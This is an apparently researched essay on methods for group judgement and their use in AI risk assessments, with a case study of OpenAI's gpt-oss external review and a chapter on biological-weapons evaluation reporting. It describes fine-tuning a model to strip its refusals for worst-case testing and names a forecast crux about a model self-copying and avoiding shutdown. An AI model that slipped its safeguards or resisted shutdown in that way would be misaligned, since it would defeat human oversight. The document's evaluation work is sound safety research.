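Organisations can't always find someone who disagrees, so they appoint a devil's advocate. An alternative is dialectical inquiry, in which one subgroup writes a plan, another writes a counter-plan from opposite assumptions, and the two debate them. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking in groups of MBA students working on a business case. Both methods produced better recommendations than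 consensus-seeking, and dialectical inquiry was the best at bringing out good assumptions. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

Later studies mostly found that an assigned critic is better than none. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation without a critique. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, reported that groups using either conflict method did better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment that scattered information as Stasser and Titus had, teams with a devil's advocate chose better than teams in free discussion but also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to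 carry out.

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team pointed out that these techniques also structure the discussion, so the gains might come from the structure rather than the criticism itself.

In experiments that compare the two, sincere dissenters stimulate better thinking than assigned critics. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted and rated the solutions people produced after hearing a minority view. An authentic dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to hold the view he had been told to argue. If that result is reliable, giving a sincere objector the official role of critic may weaken the effect of the objection. An earlier experiment by the same group may explain why, since listeners responded to a devil's advocate mainly by thinking of more reasons for their original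 position.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three, only some of which agreed at the outset, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. They measured how strongly each group preferred information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it left people less confident.

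These two experiments give a reason to doubt that an organisation can get the challenge it needs by assigning someone to provide it, and the same doubt applies to an AI system instructed to act as a critic. Neither experiment measured whether people reached a correct answer, so they don't show that authentic dissent makes a risk estimate more accurate.

### Answering to an audience

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone else. The effect depended heavily on the circumstances. People who know what the audience thinks can simply agree with it. People who have already committed themselves to a judgement put their effort into defending it. But people who have not yet formed an opinion and don't know what the audience wants to hear have to imagine several possible objections,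 some of which turn out to be good.

The review found self-critical thinking most likely when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people reached the judgement than with whether it turned out well, and entitled to ask for an explanation. People who answer only for the outcome tend to stick with a failing course of action, because changing course means admitting a mistake.

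Even accountability to the right audience can make some errors worse. In experiments where people received a useful clue along with irrelevant details, those who expected to explain themselves gave the irrelevant details more weight because they were trying to take everything into account.

Most of these experiments tested individuals, but Esser describes two by Kroon and colleagues that tested groups. In the first, accountable groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made better and less risky decisions. In the second, similar effects appeared in groups of men but not women, which makes the result hard to generalise. In line with the review's warning about outcomes, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reported that pressure to justify a decision made groups search for information in a more one-sided way, but only when the decision could turn out to be objectively wrong.

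A capability assessment can easily fail to meet these conditions. If the launch date is public and the draft already concludes that the model is below the threshold, the assessors have committed themselves before the reviewer arrives. They may also know the reviewer's opinions well enough to tailor the draft to them. An assessment comes closer to what worked in the laboratory if the assessors agree, before the tests produce results, that outsiders will examine their reasoning.

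*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) complicates the preference for process accountability. The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their reasoning (process), their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest, but those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, forecasters accountable for reasoning shared knowledge that helped others. Those accountable for both kept much of each advantage.

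Feedback may explain the conflict with the older review. Tournament forecasters learn how their questions turned out and can adjust, while volunteers in a one-hour experiment can't. It would make sense for a developer to score predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether another team with a larger budget will get the model to complete a simulated attack. An estimate of the yearly chance of a pandemic can't be scored this way, so people can only be held accountable for their reasoning.

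### Competing hypotheses on trial

Analysis of competing hypotheses, Heuer's matrix method, had been in use for decades before researchers tested it rigorously on intelligence analysts. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not on a problem where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

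*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared recently trained analysts with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Both groups contradicted themselves. For example, the probabilities they gave for mutually exclusive possibilities did not add up to 100 percent.

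The same researchers then improved the estimates without asking the analysts to reconsider them. If an analyst gives four exclusive hypotheses 40, 30, 30 and 20 percent, for example, the total is 120. The nearest set that adds up to 100 takes five points off each, giving 35, 25, 25 and 15. Correcting every analyst's figures in this general way and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 percent.

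The experiment was a limited test of Heuer's method. Real intelligence work involves deception, missing evidence and hypotheses nobody has thought of, and the probability problem contained none of these. The analysts were also new to the method. These limits are not evidence that the method improves accuracy in real work. The matrix is still a convenient record of why an analyst rejected an explanation.

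### Delphi and IDEA, with one worked round

Averaging works best when people's errors differ, and people who have just listened to the same confident colleague tend to make the same error. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, deals with this by keeping experts apart. Each gives an estimate anonymously. A facilitator sends back a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and asks everyone to reconsider, usually for two or three rounds. A later variant, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), lets experts talk between two private estimates to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but doesn't require them to agree.

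In a hypothetical example, five experts estimate what percentage of novices will succeed in a trial that a developer is about to run. The novices will attempt a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work with a model's help.

| Expert | First estimate | What came out in discussion | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Knew of an earlier trial where contamination ruined most attempts | 12% |
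| B | 20% | Had not known about that trial | 15% |
| C | 25% | Had not known about that trial | 20% |
| D | 30% | Had assumed that novices would have a supervisor | 20% |
| E | 65% | Had counted anyone who finished a single step | 28% |
| Average | 30% | | 19% |

IDEA also asks each expert for a lowest and a highest plausible value, and for the chance that the truth lies between them. In the second round, expert A gives 8 and 20 percent around a best estimate of 12 percent, and is 60 percent sure of that range. To compare ranges, the facilitator rescales each one to the same level of confidence, say 80 percent. For expert A, this means multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives a new range of about 7 to 23 percent.

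The discussion explained most of the disagreement, since expert E had been answering a different question and expert A had a fact the others lacked. It also narrowed the spread from 55 points to 16. Whether it improved the answer depends on the trial's result. If 30 percent of the novices succeed, the first average was exactly right by luck, and the discussion moved the group 11 points away from the correct answer. That could happen if, for instance, expert A's earlier trial involved a weaker model.

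In real tests, a second round usually helps. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted 12 studies in which Delphi did better than averaging separate estimates, two in which it did worse, and two ties. Delphi did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always better than individual estimates, and discussion improved them further.

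### Forecasters who disagree about AI

Explaining a disagreement and narrowing it came together in the invented round. In the best-known forecasting studies of AI risk they came apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. They forecast alone, then in teams, and earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged over months of argument.

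Results on the tournament's shorter-term questions now give some idea of which group understood AI better. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. An AI did so in July 2025. Both estimates were too low, the superforecasters' more so. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but they could still be right that extinction is very unlikely.

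The institute's next project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of reading and discussion in 2023 among 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's final median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

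The project did better at explaining the disagreement. It found little sign that either side had ignored or misunderstood the other's arguments. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive and change society more slowly, and they wanted much stronger evidence before predicting a break from humanity's long record of survival. The two sides' forecasts over a thousand years were surprisingly close, with medians of about 40 and 30 percent for some very bad outcome involving AI. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected even that finding to close only a small part of the gap.

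Readers of a risk report may learn more from an explanation of why two sides disagree than from a narrower gap between their estimates. If the two sides name the crux of their disagreement, readers know what to watch for, even if the estimates stay apart. Sides that compromise out of politeness give readers only a single number, with no way to check it.

The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for conditional estimates instead of trying to change their minds. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate was 1.5 percent if an AI model matched a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and about 0.4 percent if a package of safeguards was also in place. Most of the experts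 expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025.

The experts had judged capabilities separately from risk, so a test could refute their judgement about capabilities within months. Their conditional risk estimates may well be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. But anyone who accepted them now had to accept the higher one or say what was wrong with the test.

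### How far students resemble expert assessors

The students choosing a pilot had 25 minutes to study their material. They were paid nine euros and could win a music voucher if their group chose correctly. The experimenters had told them that one candidate was clearly the best. People assessing an AI model have weeks and can run another test, but nobody can tell them afterwards whether their answer was correct. They also work for a company that may lose a great deal of money if they reach an unwelcome answer.

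Some of the findings carry over to working adults. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found that groups whose members agreed at the start preferred information that supported their choice, and found the same with managers in a second experiment. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers over several sessions. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) studied both business undergraduates and experienced managers, and found that dialectical inquiry produced better long-term positioning in a business game than devil's advocacy or consensus.

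So students and professionals probably share the habits that make groups miss evidence. Much less is known about whether the remedies work as well on professionals, because a student loses nothing by changing her mind about a fictional pilot. The difference in setting may matter even more. Most of the experiments put a few people around a table, while an external reviewer usually sends written criticism to an organisation, which decides what to do with it. The experiments covered here did not test that arrangement.

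### Conditions the evidence supports

In the table, "strong" means that several studies with known answers agree. "Moderate" means that the studies are fairly consistent but rely on indirect measures or narrow samples, or that the support comes from a single large experiment.

| Condition | Support for better judgement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts give separate private estimates, and someone averages them | Strong, including with intelligence analysts | Does not remove an error that everyone shares |
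| Facts known to one person reach the whole group | Strong | Nearly all the evidence comes from students |
| Experts revise their estimates privately after exchanging evidence | Fairly strong | They can converge on a wrong answer |
| Some members really disagree | Moderate | Helps far more when one of them is right |
| The leader holds back a preference until the evidence is out | Moderate | The studies measure facts and options more often than accuracy |
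| Assessors know before committing that an informed audience of unknown views will examine their reasoning | Moderate | Few tests on experts with a stake in the answer |
| Assessors receive scores for accuracy | Moderate, from one large tournament | Needs outcomes that arrive soon |
| Someone plays devil's advocate | Moderate against no critic, weaker than real dissent | Can harden the original view and cause personal conflict |
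| Opposing camps debate at length | Weak for narrowing a gap, better for explaining it | Few studies, and no outcome to check the main estimates |
| Analysts fill in a matrix of competing hypotheses | None for accuracy in the two trials | Small samples and an artificial task |

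## OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025: seventeen recommendations and what became of them

In 2025 three outside reviewers sent criticism to OpenAI, which was about to publish the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI was free to ignore the criticism, an arrangement that the experiments on dissent did not include. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on material of their own choosing. OpenAI can add safeguards later or cut off a user when a model runs on its own servers, but it could do neither for copies of gpt-oss-120b that others ran once the weights were public.

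Tests of gpt-oss-120b as released would have been poor evidence of its danger, because an attacker could train away its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company therefore asked whether fine-tuning could bring the model to the "High" threshold of the Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

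### Training the model as an attacker would

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's own researchers acted as attackers. They trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and another to solve capture-the-flag hacking puzzles. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

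The fine-tuned models did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. It helped a good deal in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing, but the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025.

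Much of this argument is a relative capability assessment, so it depends on the judgement about o3, which was close. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July it treated its next system, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition, but thought that a series of small improvements could together cross the threshold.

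The evidence that fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 was also mixed. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3. But SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth in a wider assessment that included experts probing the model by hand.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what other open models already allowed people to do. In biology, Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, though rivals came close on most tests. They had not fine-tuned the rivals, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do. SecureBio had earlier found fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of an older rival, DeepSeek R1. Two newer rivals, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished its tests, and OpenAI itself found them competitive in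 a follow-up.

Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in this kind of reasoning. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open ones, a series of small steps could take open models past High without any single release looking like a significant advance.

### What the reviewers saw and what they could ask for

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. They received an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data and transcripts of test runs, and had an hour to question the draft's authors. The draft contained results from a different model, o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried out the method, so the reviewers commented before OpenAI ran the main experiment, when nobody had a gpt-oss result to defend. Research on accountability suggests that this is a good time to face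 criticism.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI could hardly have completed a laboratory trial with novices in that time, though such a trial would come closest to measuring what "High" means.

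METR did not assess the model's capabilities overall or judge the merits of releasing its weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider people with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

### Which recommendations OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six asked for additional tests, three requested information and one proposed a safeguard. It marked six as high-urgency, asking OpenAI to:

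- check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures;
- fine-tune the model on material closer to that test;
- show how scores change with more computing at test time;
- spell out what resources a poorly funded attacker would have;
- separate failures due to refusal from failures due to inability;
- state its criteria for calling a model High.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out the first five and part of the sixth. It reports that OpenAI recorded nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight: five on elicitation, two on tests and one request for information.

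OpenAI's model card combines the recommendations from all the reviewers. They made 22, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. These figures are inconsistent with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made five. Even if all five were high-urgency, adding METR's six high-urgency recommendations would give 11, not 12. The discrepancy is small, but it's a reason not to use the number of adopted recommendations to measure what a review achieved. Another reason is that OpenAI's count includes both clearer wording and new experiments.

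OpenAI explained why it rejected three high-urgency recommendations but did not say who made them. The three probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR considered all six of its own at least partly met.

One recommendation was to let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this and expected little further gain. Its results partly supported this. In cybersecurity, none of the additional methods that Wallace and colleagues tried raised scores by more than four points, and on one biology test, having many copies of the model vote did not help. But they also listed the simplicity of their scaffolds among the reasons the study might understate what an attacker could do.

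Reviewers also asked OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it gave a safety signal that the others did not, and said that broader changes to its criteria were outside the scope of this release. The third rejected proposal was to estimate how far an open model could answer questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI expected to learn little from this because closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions that most of its tests used.

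The model card does not explain why OpenAI did not act on the remaining eight recommendations. METR did receive reasons for the recommendations of its own that OpenAI rejected.

### Why so much depended on ProtocolQA

OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions. Each presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the test for comparison. The table shows how a version of o3 trained not to refuse compared with people on OpenAI's four biology tests when the company first reported the results.

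| Biology test | Lower human baseline | Higher human baseline | o3 in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | – | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% | – | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63% | 80% | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | 42% | 54% | Between the two, at 43% |

With web browsing, o3 therefore beat at least the lower baseline on all four tests. On ProtocolQA, its lead over the median expert, who scored 42 percent, was about one question. If OpenAI had defined a High model as one that beats the lower baseline on every test, o3 would have qualified in April.

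o3's ProtocolQA score turned out to be too high. The test's procedures were already public, so a model with a browser could find help online rather than rely on its own skill at diagnosing errors. In July OpenAI reported that removing more of this contamination had lowered o3's score, and that every model it tested now scored below 42 percent. For the gpt-oss assessment, it reran o3 with a list of websites blocked. o3 now beat a human baseline on three of the four tests, and METR thought ProtocolQA had become especially important to whether a model would count as High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored below 42 percent.

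This correction made the models look less dangerous, which suited a company about to release one, but the reason for it was sound. The extra training that METR had requested could have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by giving it a better chance of passing, but the model still fell short of the experts.

It isn't clear how much credit METR deserves for the correction. METR lists the correction as a response to its request for reliability checks, but OpenAI had published the lower o3 score in its ChatGPT agent documentation in July and may already have been working on the problem.

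OpenAI also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. It set the threshold at 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. All the models scored below that, with o3 the highest. OpenAI lists the test alongside ProtocolQA in its later documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI said it had made the expert baselines clearer in response to the reviewers, but one is still confusing. The model card calls 54 percent on ProtocolQA the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile of individual experts, which is a different measure.

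### The thresholds OpenAI did not publish

METR had asked what would make a model count as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models, safeguards and other considerations. When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published study, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. METR reports that OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

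Holistic judgement has merit. OpenAI's framework allows assessors to consider how reliable a test is, and ProtocolQA shows why they might need to. In April, a mechanical rule based on the lower baselines would have classified o3 as High because of one question on a contaminated test. Judgement can also make a developer more cautious. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA after the correction, but OpenAI still treated it as High.

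But outsiders have trouble checking judgements of this kind. OpenAI cited gpt-oss's weakness at debugging laboratory procedures as a reason for not rating the model High, yet it had treated ChatGPT agent as High even though the agent fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA, which tests that skill. The two decisions may well be consistent, since the agent did better than o3 on the test and fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse. Readers still have to trust that the threshold lies between the two models and that OpenAI did not place it there after seeing the scores.

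Pre-registration could dispel that suspicion only if someone outside the company could check what OpenAI wrote down and when. OpenAI could presumably have shown METR the thresholds without publishing them, since METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had already seen unpublished details of the training data on those terms.

METR would prefer public thresholds that don't change with each model, though it accepts that this is difficult when developers add new tests. It suggests that developers could update the thresholds regularly, provided that the public or outside reviewers see each version before any evaluation that uses it.

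The nondisclosure agreement also kept readers from seeing how OpenAI's treatment of the thresholds changed between the draft study and the published one. Before approving METR's account, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the two versions, which METR had used in discussing the request for clear criteria. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

### Better tests and the same conclusion

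The challenge made OpenAI state more of its reasoning. The company described the attacker it had in mind, reported how far refusals affected the scores, and explained why it kept ProtocolQA. It did not disclose the rule connecting scores to a verdict, which the two analysts in the invented example also lacked.

The review changed the experiment and the text, but there is no sign that it changed the conclusion. Its effect on the conclusion is hard to establish because the reviewers saw results for o4-mini, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss only after the review, so there is no earlier estimate for gpt-oss to compare with the final one. The reviewers may have made no difference to the conclusion, or they may have helped to prevent a worse experiment that would have reached a different conclusion.

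The tests improved. A model's failure on ProtocolQA supports the rule-out argument more strongly after researchers have trained the model on similar problems and blocked websites that could give away the answers, but it does not show that the conclusion was right. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training data was limited and the results noisy. Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough money and skill can try to refute the capability claim, but OpenAI could not recall the model if they succeeded.

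METR's review does not assess whether the release was wise. That depends partly on the benefits of open models and on how much risk is acceptable, and the reviewers' instructions covered neither. In November 2025 OpenAI described the outside assessors' role as "confirmation of the claims", which could suggest that they had endorsed the release, although OpenAI had asked them only how to improve the tests.

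## Biological-weapons assessments and the standard for reporting them

The reviewers of gpt-oss saw unpublished data and could question OpenAI's researchers. Most people who want to contest a claim about biological weapons have only what the developer chooses to publish, and sometimes that isn't enough to tell whether the claim is right.

### A difference that was "not significant"

In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the experts among them used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders marked the written answers out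 of ten for accuracy and completeness. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected within days to OpenAI's test of statistical significance. OpenAI had made the test stricter to reduce false alarms, because it had measured several outcomes. It acknowledged that the experts' gain in accuracy would have been significant if accuracy had been the only outcome. Marcus thought the stricter test was wrong for a safety study, where missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

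Each arm had 25 experts. Suppose that scores within each arm had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval around the gain of 0.88 then runs from about 0.03 to 1.73, so the gain would be barely significant in a single test. Now suppose the analyst makes ten comparisons, five for the experts and five for the students. The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by ten, so a gain has to exceed about 1.25 points to pass. At that threshold, an experiment of this size would miss a true gain of 0.88 points from GPT-4 about four times in five.

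The experiment therefore could not reliably tell a mild uplift from chance, so a result that was "not significant" did not rule one out. With the same assumed spread, the students' interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.1, so their true gain could have been larger than the gain measured in the experts.

Marcus's objection doesn't show that GPT-4 was dangerous, though. As OpenAI conceded, nobody knew how much risk a 0.88-point gain on a written plan represented, and someone with a plan would still have to make the weapon. Dropping the correction after seeing which outcome did best would also make false alarms more likely. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by naming in advance one main outcome and the smallest gain that would worry it.

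Luca Righetti, a researcher who later worked on the reporting standard described below, examined the tests for o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. He had less published information to work with than Marcus did. According to OpenAI's system card, the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable novices, who would lack hands-on skills. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Righetti argued that the results did not clearly support the claim about novices. The model did at least as well as experts on ProtocolQA, though the card did not make this clear. It also scored well on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. It did worse than experts at planning cloning experiments, but the experts had software that the model lacked, and a novice using the model could have used that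 software too.

Righetti found a gap in an argument for ruling out a dangerous capability. The scores were compatible both with a model that could not help novices much and with one that already gave them expert advice.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

By 2025 developers had begun to admit that they could no longer make this argument. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping novices with weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. In a small trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 63 percent with Opus 4 and 25 percent with only the internet. ASL-3 brought tighter security against theft of the model's weights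 and added classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones.

OpenAI's decision in July to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology followed the same reasoning.

The case for acting this way is that adding safeguards too late may help someone cause a pandemic, which is far worse than the expense and the inconvenience to some biologists of adding them too early. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report puts the expected damage from a 1 percent yearly chance of an event like COVID-19 at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. By the same arithmetic, even a yearly chance of one in 10,000 would justify spending billions a year to remove it. A good laboratory trial also takes months, and a developer that waited for the result might have released two more models by then.

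The objection is that "we cannot rule it out" is too easy to say. Failing to rule out a danger is not evidence that it exists, and a developer with poor tests will fail as readily as one with a dangerous model. It is also hard to imagine which result would later persuade the developer to remove the safeguards. Meanwhile, researchers who do legitimate work on pathogens get refusals because the developer is uncertain. A precautionary announcement also makes the product sound powerful, so readers have some reason to discount it.

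The arithmetic seems good enough to justify safeguards with few drawbacks, but it would be a weaker basis for withholding a useful model. Either way, the decision changes what outsiders need to check. Once Anthropic stopped claiming that its models lacked the capability, its case for safety depended heavily on whether the classifiers worked and covered everyone who used the models, which a test of a model's virology knowledge can't establish.

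### What STREAM asks a developer to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns Righetti's checklist for reading such reports into a standard for writing them. McCaslin and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM stands for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It covers chemical and biological weapons benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. For each of its 28 criteria, arranged in six groups, a report earns one point for satisfying the criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing.

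Suppose the invented developer from the start of this account describes in its system card the worry about novices, the 100 questions, and the scores of 62 percent for the model and 60 percent for virologists. It adds only that it tested a near-final version with refusals removed, and that an AI model graded the short answers, one mark each, against a guide written by two staff virologists. The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold.

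| Group | What the report should state | What the invented report states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability tested and the threat scenario | Both, but not why the test suits the scenario | ½ |
| | Scores that would rule the capability in or out | Nothing | 0 |
| | A sample question and answer | Nothing | 0 |
| Design and grading | Number of questions | 100 | 1 |
| | Answer format and scoring | Short answers, one mark each | 1 |
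| | Who wrote the marking guide, and any checks on it | Two staff virologists, no checks | ½ |
| | Which model graded the answers | "An AI model" | 0 |
| | How that model graded | Only that it had a guide | 0 |
| | Whether anyone compared its grades with another grader's | Nothing | 0 |
| Elicitation | The version tested | Near-final, with no estimate of how the released one differs | ½ |
| | Safeguards active, and any adjustments for them | Refusals removed, method not given | ½ |
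| | Prompts, tools and number of attempts | Nothing | 0 |
| Performance | An average or best score | 62 percent | 1 |
| | Margin of error and number of runs | Nothing | 0 |
| | Results under other test conditions | Nothing | 0 |
| Human baseline | Who the people were and how the developer found them | "Virologists" | 0 |
| | Their scores, and how their test differed | 60 percent, differences not given | ½ |
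| | What time, tools and incentives they had | Nothing | 0 |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it | A conclusion, poorly connected to the score | ½ |
| | What would have refuted it, and whether the developer wrote that down first | Nothing | 0 |
| | A forecast of performance in the near future | Nothing | 0 |
| | Time allowed for interpreting results before release | Nothing | 0 |
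| | Notable disagreements about the results | Nothing | 0 |

The report scores 6 of 23 points. The other five criteria are alternatives, three of which apply when people do the grading and two when there is no human baseline.

The two analysts argued mostly about items in the rows that score zero, such as the missing rule about scores and the missing margin of error. A fuller report would have left them less to guess, though they might still have disagreed.

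Developers may keep some details private because a sample question might help an attacker or leak into the training data of later models. STREAM therefore gives credit for withheld details if the developer has shown them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body publicly confirms this. Otherwise, it counts only what appears in the report. A human baseline published in someone else's paper gets no credit, because few readers would look for it.

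STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could use a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks, but the description would let outsiders see that the test was useless. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The first version also leaves out trials with human participants, open-ended probing by experts, and safeguards.

### How three real reports fared

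*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available. They came out before the standard did, so the companies were not ignoring a standard they knew about.

| Report | Test with the most criteria at least partly met | Criteria met |
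|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | A set of laboratory-biology tests | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology troubleshooting, tied with a test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 |

These are each company's best results. OpenAI's long-answer test on biological risk met only 8 of 22 criteria. At least one of the three reports met each of 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, so each company could have improved by copying the others. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

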